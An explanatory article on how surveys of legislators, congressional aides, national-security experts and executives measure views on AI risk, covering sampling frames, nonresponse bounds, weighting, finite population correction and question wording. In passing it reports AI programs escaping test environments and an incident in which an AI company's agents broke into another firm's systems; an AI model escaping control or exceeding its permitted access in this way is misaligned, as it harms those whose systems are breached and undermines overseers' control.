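# Surveys of Policymakers, Legislative Staff and Other Elites on AI Risk

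## What elite surveys on AI are and how they are used

Elite surveys on AI are polls of people whose positions give them more than ordinary influence over policy: legislators, senior aides, officials, military officers, chief executives. Pollsters ask them how dangerous they think artificial intelligence is, what governments should do about it and, quite often, what governments will in fact do. (Some studies use "elite" more loosely, for anyone with high education, income and occupation.)

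In one such survey, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 people with expertise in US national security between April and July 2026. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33% (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

The 33% figure is the median answer, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The web page on which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) presents the report appears to treat the figure instead as a share of respondents, stating that 33% "expected that scenario to occur". The survey covered 111 well-placed people, 87% of whom serve or have served in government, but their answers may not represent the view of the national-security community. The institute found respondents through professional networks and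 asked them to suggest others, and the researchers warn that people who already see AI as an important issue may be overrepresented. Whether the figure describes anyone beyond the respondents depends on this recruitment method and on exactly what the institute asked.

### The groups and their sizes

The populations surveyed are small. The British House of Commons has 650 members, and the US Congress has 535 voting members, 435 in the House of Representatives and 100 in the Senate. Congressional aides number "12,000+" according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a series of posts on what those aides think, and other outlets repeat the figure.

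Nobody seems to publish an authoritative count. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, had to count entries in the House telephone directory and found 9,247 people, including 2,973 in members' district offices. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, did the same for the Senate and found 6,019, including 1,655 in the states. The combined total is about 15,300, or about 10,600 without the local offices, and neither matches the figure of 12,000. Both totals include people with no part in AI policy, such as the staff of the House's Sergeant at Arms. The aides who shape a member's position are a much smaller group. Punchbowl News, a Washington news company that polls aides several times a year, limits its survey to chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors, press secretaries and staff directors, according to *The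 Canvass 2025* (2025).

Other groups have no clear boundary. A "national-security practitioner" might be a retired general, a diplomat or a scientist at a weapons laboratory, and "chief executive" covers both the head of Walmart and the head of a twelve-person firm. In early 2026, the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 people described in *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) as federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers". The last category could include many people who hold no public office.

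Pollsters have far fewer legislators to recruit than voters, who number tens of millions in Britain and well over a hundred million in the United States. YouGov's *UK MPs Omnibus*, a monthly survey on which clients can buy questions, reaches 100 members each time, about 15% of the House of Commons. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, treat the small number of possible respondents as a basic difficulty of the field.

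### Who commissions them, and why

The scholarly case for surveying elites about AI is that people in power act on what they believe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in the 1970s that many conflicts arise because leaders misread their situation, even when their interests don't really clash. By the same logic, an official who overrates an AI system may rely on it too much, and one who underrates it may ignore a threat. On this view, even a mistaken belief is worth knowing about if the person who holds it can act on it. The argument is therefore weaker for samples that mix serving officials with retired ones and outside experts.

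Many buyers have more practical aims. YouGov offers its survey of MPs to clients who want to check their reputation, gauge support for an issue or plan a public affairs campaign. Penta Group paired its survey with a simulation of the congressional primaries of 2 June 2026, and addressed the result to "companies watching Washington". The market is growing. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) reported that AI-related lobbying income reached a record high in the last quarter of 2025.

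Some sponsors have a position on the issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the national-security survey, hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the published results suggests otherwise. A sponsor can still influence which questions go into a survey and which answers go into the press release, so a careful reader looks for the full questionnaire and tables.

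### Sampling terms

The **target population** is everyone the survey is meant to describe. The **sampling frame** is the list from which the pollster invites people. For MPs, the two are the same because the names of all 650 are public. For House aides, the closest substitute for a frame is the telephone directory, which Petersen cautions may omit some current staff and list some who have left. There is no list of national-security practitioners.

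In a **random sample**, the pollster selects people from a list at random and knows each person's probability of being invited. A **convenience sample** consists of whoever the researchers could reach. **Snowball recruitment** extends a convenience sample by asking those people for more names. Some convenience samples are made up of volunteers. Punchbowl News, for example, invites senior congressional staff to sign up for its survey through a link in its newsletter.

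The **response rate** is the share of those invited who complete the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires, a rate of 32%. Verian (2026), in a British public poll on AI, obtained 1,427 responses from 5,803 invitations, roughly a quarter. Verian's poll is the better guide to its population despite the lower rate, because Verian knew each person's chance of selection and could correct for it. **Nonresponse bias** occurs when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not, and it cannot be detected from the response rate alone.

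**Weighting** means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. YouGov (2023) surveyed 87 male and 27 female MPs. It counted the men as 75 and the women as 39, so each woman's answer counted about 1.4 times and each man's about 0.9 times. This corrects the ratio of men to women, but the results could still be skewed if the 27 women who replied think differently from the women who did not.

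Weighting also requires data on the whole population being surveyed, which is unusually easy to get for legislatures. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) weighted its sample of 100 MPs by party, region, age, length of service and the marginality of their seats, all of which are on the public record. No comparable record exists for national-security practitioners.

The **margin of error** is the range of chance error in a random sample. At the 95% confidence level used here, if the pollster drew the sample repeatedly, the range around the result would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults from a randomly recruited panel, has a margin of between three and four percentage points. Nonresponse bias adds error that this margin doesn't include. A convenience sample isn't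 drawn at random, so this kind of chance error can't be calculated for it, and a margin printed beside its results means little.

A large sample can still be biased if it isn't drawn at random. In their foreword to the national-security report, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner describe a sample size "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but no sample size can ensure this. A thousand people recruited from the same address books would probably lean the same way as the report's 111 respondents.

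### The AI terms in the questions

"Catastrophe" has no fixed meaning, so if a survey doesn't define it, one respondent may think of a power cut and another of a pandemic. The Institute for Security and Technology defined it as at least 10 million deaths.

**Extinction** is the death of all humans. The term entered polling largely through a one-sentence statement issued in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters then quoted the statement to respondents word for word. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists a July 2023 national poll and a survey of Harvard students among the surveys that used it. Agreement with the statement is hard to convert into a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction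 at one in a thousand could sincerely agree, since that is a large risk when everyone's life is at stake.

**Loss of control** means AI systems operating outside effective human control. The term can cover a program that escapes its test environment for an afternoon, and several roughly similar incidents came to light in July and August 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary describes a far more serious case, in which humans have no way to regain control. Two surveys that report on "loss of control" may therefore measure fears of very different events.

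**Superintelligence** is AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. Questionnaires often pair it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches humans at most of that work.

**Regulation** ranges from a duty to label chatbots to a licence for training large models. In the United States it also raises the question of which government should regulate. **Federal preemption** means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) says that for AI it would "block individual states from enacting unique AI safeguards". Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in 2026 alone. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but federal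 agencies had missed several of its deadlines by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). An aide who tells a pollster that the federal government should regulate AI may want national rules in addition to the states' rules, or a single light national rule that replaces them.

### Risk, policy and prediction

An opinion on risk is a belief about the world, such as how likely a catastrophe is. An opinion on policy is a view of what a government ought to do. A legislative forecast is a guess at what the government will do. Headline writers easily confuse the three, but a person's answer to one need not imply their answer to another. A senator could believe there is a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI and still vote against a licensing law, for fear that China would not pass one. An MP who finds talk of extinction silly might want strict rules on chatbots for children.

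A 2023 Punchbowl News survey of congressional aides included both a forecast and a policy question. According to *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, it asked aides how likely Congress was to pass AI regulation that year, and how important it was to the member they worked for that Congress prioritise legislation on AI's risks. Most aides said their member thought this was important, but few expected a law. The forecast alone might have suggested that Congress was indifferent. The answers to the policy question are **proxy reports**, meaning that aides answered on the member's behalf and may have been guessing.

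The three also differ in how well they can be checked. A forecast about this year's legislation can be checked at the end of December, and a legislator's stated policy can be compared, at least roughly, with later votes. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 cannot be checked in time to be useful. Respondents also know more about some of these questions than others. A chief of staff who has watched many bills die knows something about which ones pass, but the job gives no special insight into whether AI systems will escape human control. Such a person's estimate of the danger is therefore only weak evidence about the danger, though it is evidence about how Congress may behave.

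### From 2022 to 2026

Hardly anyone had surveyed policymakers about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compares survey waves from 2022 and 2023, identifies only one earlier study of US policymakers. In that study, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 local officials about the adoption of technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, not about extinction risk.

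Several quick polls followed in 2023. In June the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld polled 119 chief executives at a summit that Egan, reporting for CNN, described as virtual; Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) put the attendance at 200. The same month a British policy network published Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), for which YouGov had questioned members of Parliament. Punchbowl News was adding AI to its questions for congressional aides. The organisers could work quickly because they could already reach the people they wanted through a gathering of executives, a pollster with regular access to MPs and a standing survey of aides. A few questions on AI were easy to add but left little room for definitions.

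Larger and more specialised surveys followed in 2025 and 2026. Punchbowl News ran five waves of its Capitol Hill survey in 2025. That October, the Institute for Security and Technology announced its national-security project in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), citing "limited empirical research" on how national-security professionals see advanced AI. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and respondents could claim $150. Penta Group conducted 2,060 interviews from February to April 2026. A reporter at NOTUS, a Washington news site, instead built a database of public statements about AI by members of Congress.

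That reporter found that views in Congress now largely follow party lines, after being more bipartisan a few years earlier. A 2023 poll of aides is therefore poor evidence about Congress in late 2026, and even a few days can matter. The Institute for Security and Technology stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI published its account of a security incident in which its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The median estimate of 33% predates that disclosure, although the report containing it came out in September and discusses the incident at length.

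## Defining the group and drawing the sample

Whom a survey's results describe depends on choices the researchers make before anyone answers a question: who belongs to the group, where to find their names, whom to invite and how to get busy offices to respond.

### Who belongs to the group

Political scientists often define an elite by the positional method, which López (2022) sets out in *The effect of sampling mode on response rate and bias*. The researcher identifies the most influential organisations in a country, then the positions of command inside them, then the people who hold those positions. Two researchers who follow the same rules should end up with nearly the same names. The method is quick to apply to a legislature, but for AI policy the first step requires judgement, since someone has to decide whether a think tank or an AI company counts as an influential organisation. The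 method also misses people who have influence without holding a post, such as a retired general who still advises ministers.

The alternative is to define the group by experience. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sought practitioners and experts with "significant experience" in fields ranging from intelligence analysis and diplomacy to AI policy. This approach includes knowledgeable people who have left office, but nobody can list everyone who qualifies, so in practice the recruiters decide who belongs. Of the respondents, 55% gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise and 16% gave intelligence. That may look lopsided for a survey of national-security professionals, but any skew can't be measured because the group's true proportions are unknown.

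Loose definitions also make surveys hard to compare. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, both asked American technology workers about military uses of AI. These workers are not a political elite, but researchers have to find them and persuade them to take part in much the same way. CSET sampled people with AI skills at AI companies. RAND sampled software engineers who had graduated from top-ranked universities, worked for large Silicon Valley firms or worked for defence contractors. Engineers at defence contractors have already agreed to do military work, so the two surveys could have produced different results just because they sampled different people.

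### Finding or building a list

A complete list of the population lets a researcher rule out **coverage error**, which arises when the list omits people who belong to the group. *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?* (2023) describes a survey of the New Jersey legislature in which Morgan, Roman and colleagues had contact details for all 120 members, so every missing answer was a case of nonresponse. They had to assemble the list by hand from public sources because New Jersey had no complete dataset of its officials.

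Where no register exists, researchers can sometimes build a substitute. For the CSET survey, Aiken, Kagan and Page used the networking site LinkedIn, as they describe in the original report, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020). They searched for people who listed at least one of seven skills, such as machine learning or computer vision, and chose the six US metropolitan areas with the most of them. Within each area, they picked the companies with the highest concentration of such people, in three size brackets, and then drew employees at random. They got email addresses from online profiles and email lookup services.

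The main merit of a built list is that anyone can repeat these steps or object to them. Its gaps are also fairly easy to find. The LinkedIn list left out AI workers in Austin and Chicago and anyone who had not listed a relevant skill, and it included too few people from small firms, for which data were scarce. Aiken and colleagues therefore do not generalise beyond the six areas. Replies to the invitations can also reveal errors in a list. Some of the people who declined the CSET survey replied that they had received it in error.

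López points out that researchers have built lists even of the very rich from existing records. So when researchers say there is no list of a group, sometimes they mean that they didn't have the budget to build one.

### Choosing whom to invite

López tested whether random sampling is practical for elites, using 282 samples of national elites from surveys fielded between 1959 and 2020. Many specialists think it is impractical because they expect powerful people to refuse a stranger, leaving a small sample of minor figures. They advise researchers to pick suitable people deliberately. Random samples had an average response rate of 80%, compared with 50% for deliberately chosen or merely available ones. Much of that gap reflected other differences between the surveys, such as whether interviewers met people face to face. When López adjusted for these, the gap shrank towards zero, but random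 samples never had the lower response rate.

López also compared the makeup of the samples, using data on 2,658 party politicians in seven Latin American countries. The average age in the random samples was within about half a year of the true figure, while in the deliberate samples it was two and a half years too high. The two methods gave similar results on sex and left-right ideology. This is good evidence that a random draw does no harm, though it does not cover opinions on a specialised subject like AI. It also comes mostly from surveys whose interviewers put in a lot of effort. Only two of the random samples relied on mailed questionnaires, both in a study of American economic elites, where 16% of the business leaders and 7% of the super-rich replied.

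In a classic success from 1959, the political scientist James Robinson picked 100 congressional offices at random and sent three graduate students to Washington. They interviewed 45 members of Congress within a week and 90 by the end of the term. López suspects that repeating this may be virtually impossible now. The design is still instructive, because a team with limited time can pursue 100 people more persistently than all 535 members of Congress. If the team invites everyone and most ignore the invitation, the respondents have selected themselves.

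A standing panel saves most of this work. The polling firm Savanta, on its *MPs* page, offers a survey of British MPs every month that Parliament sits, and says it has run political panels for nearly 20 years. YouGov's *MPs Omnibus* (2017), a price list for its monthly survey, says that its 100 MPs match the House of Commons by party, region, gender and length of tenure. YouGov now delivers results four weeks after fieldwork starts. Regular surveys make it possible to follow a trend, and because clients buy questions on many subjects, MPs don't need to be interested in AI to take part. However, the firm may be surveying the same cooperative members repeatedly. A table that gives only the fixed total of 100 also doesn't show how many MPs the firm approached or how many refused.

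Polling at an event can reach people who would not open a questionnaire. At the Yale summit of June 2023, 119 chief executives answered a poll. But even if everyone in the room answers, the results describe only the audience. The host selected the guests, those who came had chosen to attend, and they may have heard an hour of speeches on the subject before voting. A write-up that attributes the results to "chief executives" rather than "executives at the summit" generalizes beyond the sample.

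Personal networks are often the only way to reach people whose jobs make them wary. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021), an article on a political science blog, reports that members of foreign-policy elites were more willing to take part when promises of anonymity and approval by an ethics board made them feel safe, and when they understood what they would gain. An introduction from a trusted colleague probably helps in the same way. Snowball recruitment then reaches more people, but it tends to stay within one circle because respondents recommend people they know and people they think will find the topic interesting. As a result, nearly all respondents usually share some trait that the wider group presumably does not. In the national-security survey, for example, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Respondent-driven sampling, a variant of snowball recruitment, limits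 how many people each respondent can recruit and records who recruited whom, so that researchers can partly correct for these links.

### Getting past the office

Someone else usually reads a legislator's mail. In New Jersey, Morgan and colleagues emailed all 120 members twice and heard from 24%, which they call "abysmal". They had reason to expect more, because the questionnaire took five minutes, asked only for demographic facts, and existed because of a law that 109 of the members had voted for. When they telephoned the chiefs of staff and aides of those who had not replied, they learned that legislators seldom looked at their official email. After a few reluctant answers, the callers began to stress that the survey contained no political questions. The calls brought in another 31% of the members, for a total of 55%. A half-hour survey with political questions would probably get a lower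 response rate from the same effort.

Vis and Stolwijk measured how the method of contact affected response rates across 342 surveys of politicians in 58 countries. After controlling for country, project, year and type of politician, they found that response rates were about 21 percentage points lower for postal surveys than for face-to-face interviews, and about 23 points lower for online surveys. When surveys offered both paper and online versions, the gap was 14 points. They found no general decline in response rates over three decades, whereas López found a clear fall. The results may be compatible, since López looked at trends across many studies and Vis and Stolwijk controlled for differences between projects. The method of contact matters more for planning a survey than either finding about trends.

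Experienced researchers whom Vis and Stolwijk consulted recommend persistence. Most send two or three reminders, and some of the literature describes as many as nine contacts before an appointment. Several suggested first approaching the speaker or a party leader, who can provide access to many members at once. But if a party leader refuses, the researcher may lose the whole party, as happened to Vis and Stolwijk. The sample then has a gap that is easy to see in a table of respondents by party.

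A less visible failure occurs when an aide fills in the questionnaire instead of the politician. Vis and Stolwijk relay the suggestion to ask, as the last question, whether the respondent is the politician or a member of staff. They also cite older advice to keep the explanation of the study simple, because a detailed one encourages the politician to hand the survey to a specialist. In a survey on AI, that specialist is likely to be the aide who knows the subject best, and the aide's opinion could differ a good deal from the politician's.

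People in higher positions in companies and other organisations are less likely to respond to surveys, according to *Organizations and Survey Research*. A survey of "senior executives" can therefore end up with mostly the least senior people who qualify, which a breakdown by job title will reveal. In a randomised experiment reported in *Accessibility and equity in the research process*, elites were more likely to schedule an interview when a woman contacted them, so a team that divides its contacts among several recruiters should record who contacted whom.

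### Weighting the answers

In the New Jersey legislature, 71% of women responded, compared with 47% of men. As a result, women made up 44% of respondents but 34% of members. Weighting by sex would correct this imbalance.

Weighting becomes unstable in small groups. If two members of a minor party represent twenty, one person's answer can shift the result. Large weights are a warning sign, but readers can't see them when a pollster publishes only weighted figures. YouGov mentions "small weightings" in its price list, which suggests that its samples are close to the right proportions before weighting, though only on the characteristics it has chosen to match.

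### The margin of error in a small population

Most published margins of error assume that the sample is a very small share of the population. Legislatures are small enough for this assumption to fail, and correcting for their size makes the margin of error smaller.

Suppose a pollster draws *n* people at random from a population of *N*, in which a share *P* would answer yes. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. A single draw then has a variance of *P*(1 − *P*). In a huge population the draws are practically independent, and the variance of the sample's share is *P*(1 − *P*)/*n*. In a small population each yes that the pollster draws leaves fewer to find, which gives any two draws a covariance of −*P*(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1). Adding the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, and dividing by *n*², gives:

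variance = [*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*] × [(*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)]

Statisticians call the second factor the **finite population correction**. It is close to 1 for a tiny sample and falls to 0 when the pollster has interviewed everyone in the group, which leaves no chance error. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

YouGov's 2023 survey on AI for the policy network Appraise covered 108 of the 650 MPs. For an answer of 50%, the uncorrected margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/108), or 9.4 percentage points. The finite population correction multiplies this by √(542/649), about 0.91, reducing it to 8.6 points.

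The margin of error grows quickly when the pollster reports results for each party separately. The figures below are based on illustrative party sizes, assuming the 108 interviews are split among parties in proportion to their seats.

| Group | Seats | MPs interviewed | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole House | 650 | 108 | ±8.6 points |
| Large party | 350 | 58 | ±11.8 points |
| Medium party | 200 | 33 | ±15.6 points |
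| Small party | 70 | 12 | ±26 points |

When answers are near 50%, the large and medium parties would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Journalists often treat much smaller gaps as real. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*, a news report on the Appraise survey, reports that 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs had confidence in regulators, and describes the opposition as "even more sceptical". In any group of fewer than 100 people, one person accounts for more than one percentage point, so the difference between the parties was smaller than the effect of a single MP's answer.

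### What silence can hide

None of these margins covers nonresponse, and the error that nonresponse can cause is far larger.

Let *r* be the share of invited people who respond, *p* the share of respondents who say yes, and *q* the unknown share of nonrespondents who would have said yes. The share of all invited people who would say yes is then *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, this share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*), a range as wide as the share of people who did not respond.

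In the national-security survey, 111 of the 350 people invited responded, so the response rate *r* is about 0.32. In one of its headline results, 26% of respondents, or about 29 people, saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The share among all 350 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 239 nonrespondents agreed, to 77%, if all of them did.

Even this range is slightly too narrow. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculate each percentage from the people who gave a valid answer to that question, and there may have been fewer than 111 of them. If only 100 had answered this one, the range would be 7% to 79%. The range also covers only the 350 people on the invitation list, not the thousands of practitioners who weren't invited.

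The extremes are implausible, and the same calculation gives wide ranges even for good surveys. Verian's British public poll, which used a random sample and had a response rate of about a quarter, has a range about 75 points wide. Any survey with substantial nonresponse requires assumptions about the people who didn't respond. It helps to state those assumptions and check how much the results depend on them.

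If nonrespondents hold the same views as respondents, the figure for the whole group is 26%. Most write-ups rely on this assumption without stating it. A weaker assumption is that the two groups differ by no more than 15 points in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 16% to 36%. Another is that people who worry about AI are keener to answer a survey about it, so nonrespondents are no more worried than respondents. The range is then 8% to 26%, which makes the published figure a maximum. This last assumption is a reasonable guess for this survey, but it could be wrong because AI enthusiasts also like to talk about AI.

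Outside data can replace some of the guessing. The most direct method is to pick some nonrespondents at random and try much harder to get answers from them. If the researchers had picked 40 of the 239 nonrespondents, got answers from 32, and found 6 who gave the catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance, the true number among the 40 would be between 6 and 14, depending on the eight who still refused. Applying those proportions to all 239 would narrow the range for the 350 to between 18% and 32%, before allowing for chance error in the choice of 40. Telephoning a few dozen nonrespondents would have improved the survey more than sending several hundred extra invitations to the same networks.

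Cheaper checks for nonresponse bias give weaker evidence. Researchers can compare people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders, assuming that late respondents resemble those who never reply. They can also compare respondents with the full list on anything they know about both. A low response rate makes a large error possible but does not prove that one occurred. Vis and Stolwijk cite an experiment by Fisher and Herrick with US state legislators, in which a postal survey had a response rate of about 30% and an internet survey about 10%, yet both samples were representative.

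### How low response can fall

The surveys of technology workers show how low response rates can be. Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people and received 160 responses, a rate of 4%, or 3% counting only complete questionnaires. CSET's later comparison with the RAND survey instead gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%, which would imply nearly 12,000 invitations. The 4% figure is better supported because the original report documents its calculation. RAND received 1,178 responses, a rate of 1.1%, which implies that it invited more than 100,000 people.

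In the CSET survey, 38% of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the US Department of Defense. Only 4% of those invited responded, so the share among everyone invited could be anything from 2% to 98%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. RAND's sample is about seven times as large, which reduces chance error but not the uncertainty from nonresponse, and its range is even wider than CSET's.

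Aiken and colleagues tried to find out why so few people answered. They sent some people an invitation that didn't mention national defence and security, but this made no discernible difference to the response rate. People who explained why they declined gave varied reasons, including lack of time, lack of opinions and discomfort. The respondents also resembled the people on the list in location and employer size. San Francisco, for instance, accounted for 39% of the list and 32% of the respondents. These findings make gross distortion less likely. But similar employer sizes are weak evidence that the two groups of engineers hold similar opinions of the Pentagon, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may still differ in relevant attitudes.

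### Selection by interest in AI

Interest in AI is the attitude most likely to distort a survey about AI, and recruiters sometimes appeal to it. In planning the RAND survey, the Department of Defense told the US budget office that the main way to reduce nonresponse bias would be to emphasise how much the topic mattered to software engineers. This may well raise the number of replies, but it could also make the bias worse, because the appeal works best on people who already have strong views. Ryseff's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* presented the study against a background of petitions and walkouts at technology companies, which would have given some engineers a reason to answer and others a reason to keep quiet.

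A made-up legislature shows why ordinary weighting doesn't help. Suppose that 20% of members follow AI closely and 60% of those are worried about it, while only 20% of the other members are worried. Overall, 28% of members are worried. If half of the close followers answer the survey but only a tenth of the rest do, close followers make up 56% of respondents, and 42% of respondents are worried.

If both parties contain the same mix of followers and non-followers, and respond in the same way, the figure is 42% in each. Weighting the sample by party, or by region or sex if the same holds there, will make the sample match the legislature on that characteristic but leave the figure at 42%. Weighting removes a bias only if the characteristics it uses are related to both the decision to answer and the opinion.

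To correct for selection by interest, the pollster would need to know how many members of the whole legislature follow AI closely. Public records offer rough substitutes, such as seats on technology committees or bills sponsored. It's easier to prevent the problem by putting a few AI questions into a survey on many subjects, with an invitation that doesn't mention AI. This is the strongest argument for the standing panels of MPs, despite their other faults. In a specialist survey of 30 to 50 minutes, the pollster can't hide the topic, but can ask how closely respondents follow AI and report the results separately for those who follow it closely and those who don't. If the two groups answer similarly, selection by interest matters less.

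### What to ask the pollster

The number of invitations is the most important item to look for, because without it nobody can calculate the nonresponse range. A reader should also expect:

- the rule that decided who belonged to the group, and how many respondents currently hold a post that qualifies them
- the source and date of the list, and the kinds of people it is known to miss
- the way the researchers chose people from it and, for snowball recruitment, the number of starting contacts and the number of respondents who came through referrals
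- the number of people who started and who finished, and whether the response rate counts partial answers
- the wording of the invitation, including whether it mentioned AI, named a sponsor or offered payment
- the method of contact and the number of reminders, with separate counts if some people answered in an interview, as 16 of the 111 national-security respondents did
- whether the office-holder or an aide filled in the questionnaire
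- the number of people behind each percentage, for the whole sample and for every party or subgroup
- the characteristics used for weighting, the largest weight and the unweighted results
- any comparison between those who answered and those who did not
- for a printed margin of error, whether the sample was a random draw and whether the margin includes the correction for a small population

A pollster can disclose all of this without identifying a respondent. Breakdowns of the results can reveal who responded, however, because a table by party, region and length of service may have a cell containing only one MP. A pollster who promised anonymity has good reason to merge such cells, but not to withhold the number of people invited.

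## Writing questions on catastrophe and regulation

Even a good sample can produce useless results if the questions don't suit the people answering them. Legislators, officials and executives are short of time, careful about what they reveal and often very sure of their own judgement.

### Designing for busy and guarded people

Vis and Stolwijk advise researchers to keep elite surveys short. This is hard in a survey on AI because definitions take up space. One solution is to let people skip subjects they know little about. In the national-security survey, everyone answered the general sections, but only 42 people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, answered the section on cybersecurity.

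Offering money seems to do little to persuade elites to answer surveys. In an older experiment that Vis and Stolwijk describe, offering experts $25 or $50 raised the response rate slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Payment can also be inappropriate for people in public office. Researchers can instead promise them a practical report on the results, or donate to a charity of the respondent's choice.

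An interviewer can explain a term and can see who is answering, but respondents may be less frank with a person than with a web form. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the 16 people they interviewed, but think it unlikely to have affected the overall results. If half of the 16 had changed an answer to make a better impression, the result would have moved by about seven percentage points. A shift of that size could reverse a close result but not a majority of 96%.

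Background questions can undermine a promise of anonymity. One national-security respondent reported 42 years of government service, a detail that could help identify them. Pollsters can reduce this risk by asking only for details they will use and offering broad answer categories.

Researchers also need to decide in advance whether an aide may answer for a legislator. The aide may know more than the legislator about factual matters, such as which AI tools the office uses. But an aide's answer to an opinion question is a proxy report, and researchers should count it separately.

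Leaving out a "don't know" option forces uncertain people to choose a side. In the Yale poll of chief executives, the published answers on whether AI could destroy humanity add up to 100% without one. Merging "don't know" with another answer also loses information. When Punchbowl News asked aides about their members' priorities, it reported 23% of aides in a single category, "neither/I don't know", which combines members who are indifferent to AI legislation with members whose aides don't know their priorities.

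Conversely, cautious people may choose "don't know" to avoid committing themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a useful alternative. The researchers asked respondents for a probability and then for their confidence in it, on a five-point scale from "pure guess" to a "firm, unchangeable view".

### What a "yes" means in each catastrophe question

Surveys that produce headlines about AI catastrophe have asked about quite different things.

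| What respondents judged | Who answered | Form of answer | What a "yes" or a high answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has the potential to destroy humanity within five or ten years | Chief executives | A period, or "never" | This could happen, however unlikely it is |
| AI causes more than 10 million deaths before 2050 | National-security professionals | Probability ranges | A huge disaster is likely, but most people could survive it |
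| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | National-security professionals | Probability ranges | Everyone is likely to die |
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | National-security professionals | Any number from 0 to 100 | Control is likely to fail, but nobody need die |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Audience at a public event | Agree-disagree scale | The risk deserves serious effort, at no stated probability |
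| Congress should prioritise legislation to reduce AI's risks | Congressional aides, about their members | Importance scale | The member wants some law about some risk |

Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 42% of the chief executives said AI could potentially do this within five or ten years. A chief executive who put the chance at one in a million could honestly have agreed with that wording. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* described the same answers more strongly, saying that 42% "expected it might" happen. The other 58% chose an answer that combined two opinions, that AI could never destroy humanity and that they were not worried. The survey had no suitable answer for someone who expected the danger in 20 years, or who thought it possible but wasn't worried.

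In a separate question, 58% of the executives said that the potential catastrophe from AI was not overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% must have said both that AI would never destroy humanity and that the catastrophe was not overstated. The two answers are consistent if these executives had a smaller catastrophe in mind, but we can't infer much about an executive's answer to one question from their answer to the other.

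The percentages also measure different things. If every member of a group puts the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 5%, then 100% will say yes when asked whether AI could do this, the median probability will be 5%, and the share who see at least a one-in-ten chance will be 0%. All three figures describe the same beliefs, so comparing the 42% of chief executives with the national-security respondents' median of 33% for loss of control does not show which group is more worried.

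Ranking events by respondents' probability estimates is risky, even when one event includes another. Human extinction through a failure to control AI is one form of human extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet in an earlier round of the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers gave a median of 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, and many answers were close to 5% or 10%, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

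The national-security survey asked the same sample several differently worded questions, so differences between groups can't explain the differences in answers. Most respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 below 5%, far lower than their median estimate for loss of control. Many may believe that humanity could lose control of AI without millions of people dying. But respondents could type any number for loss of control and had to choose from ranges for catastrophe, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the answer format.

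### Ranges, open numbers and agreement scales

Questions that offer **probability ranges**, or bins, are quick to answer and suit people who have a rough sense of the odds but no exact figure. However, respondents can take the choice of ranges as a sign of which answers are normal. If five of seven ranges lie below 10%, a respondent with no firm opinion may assume that a sensible answer is low. This is a form of **anchoring**, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

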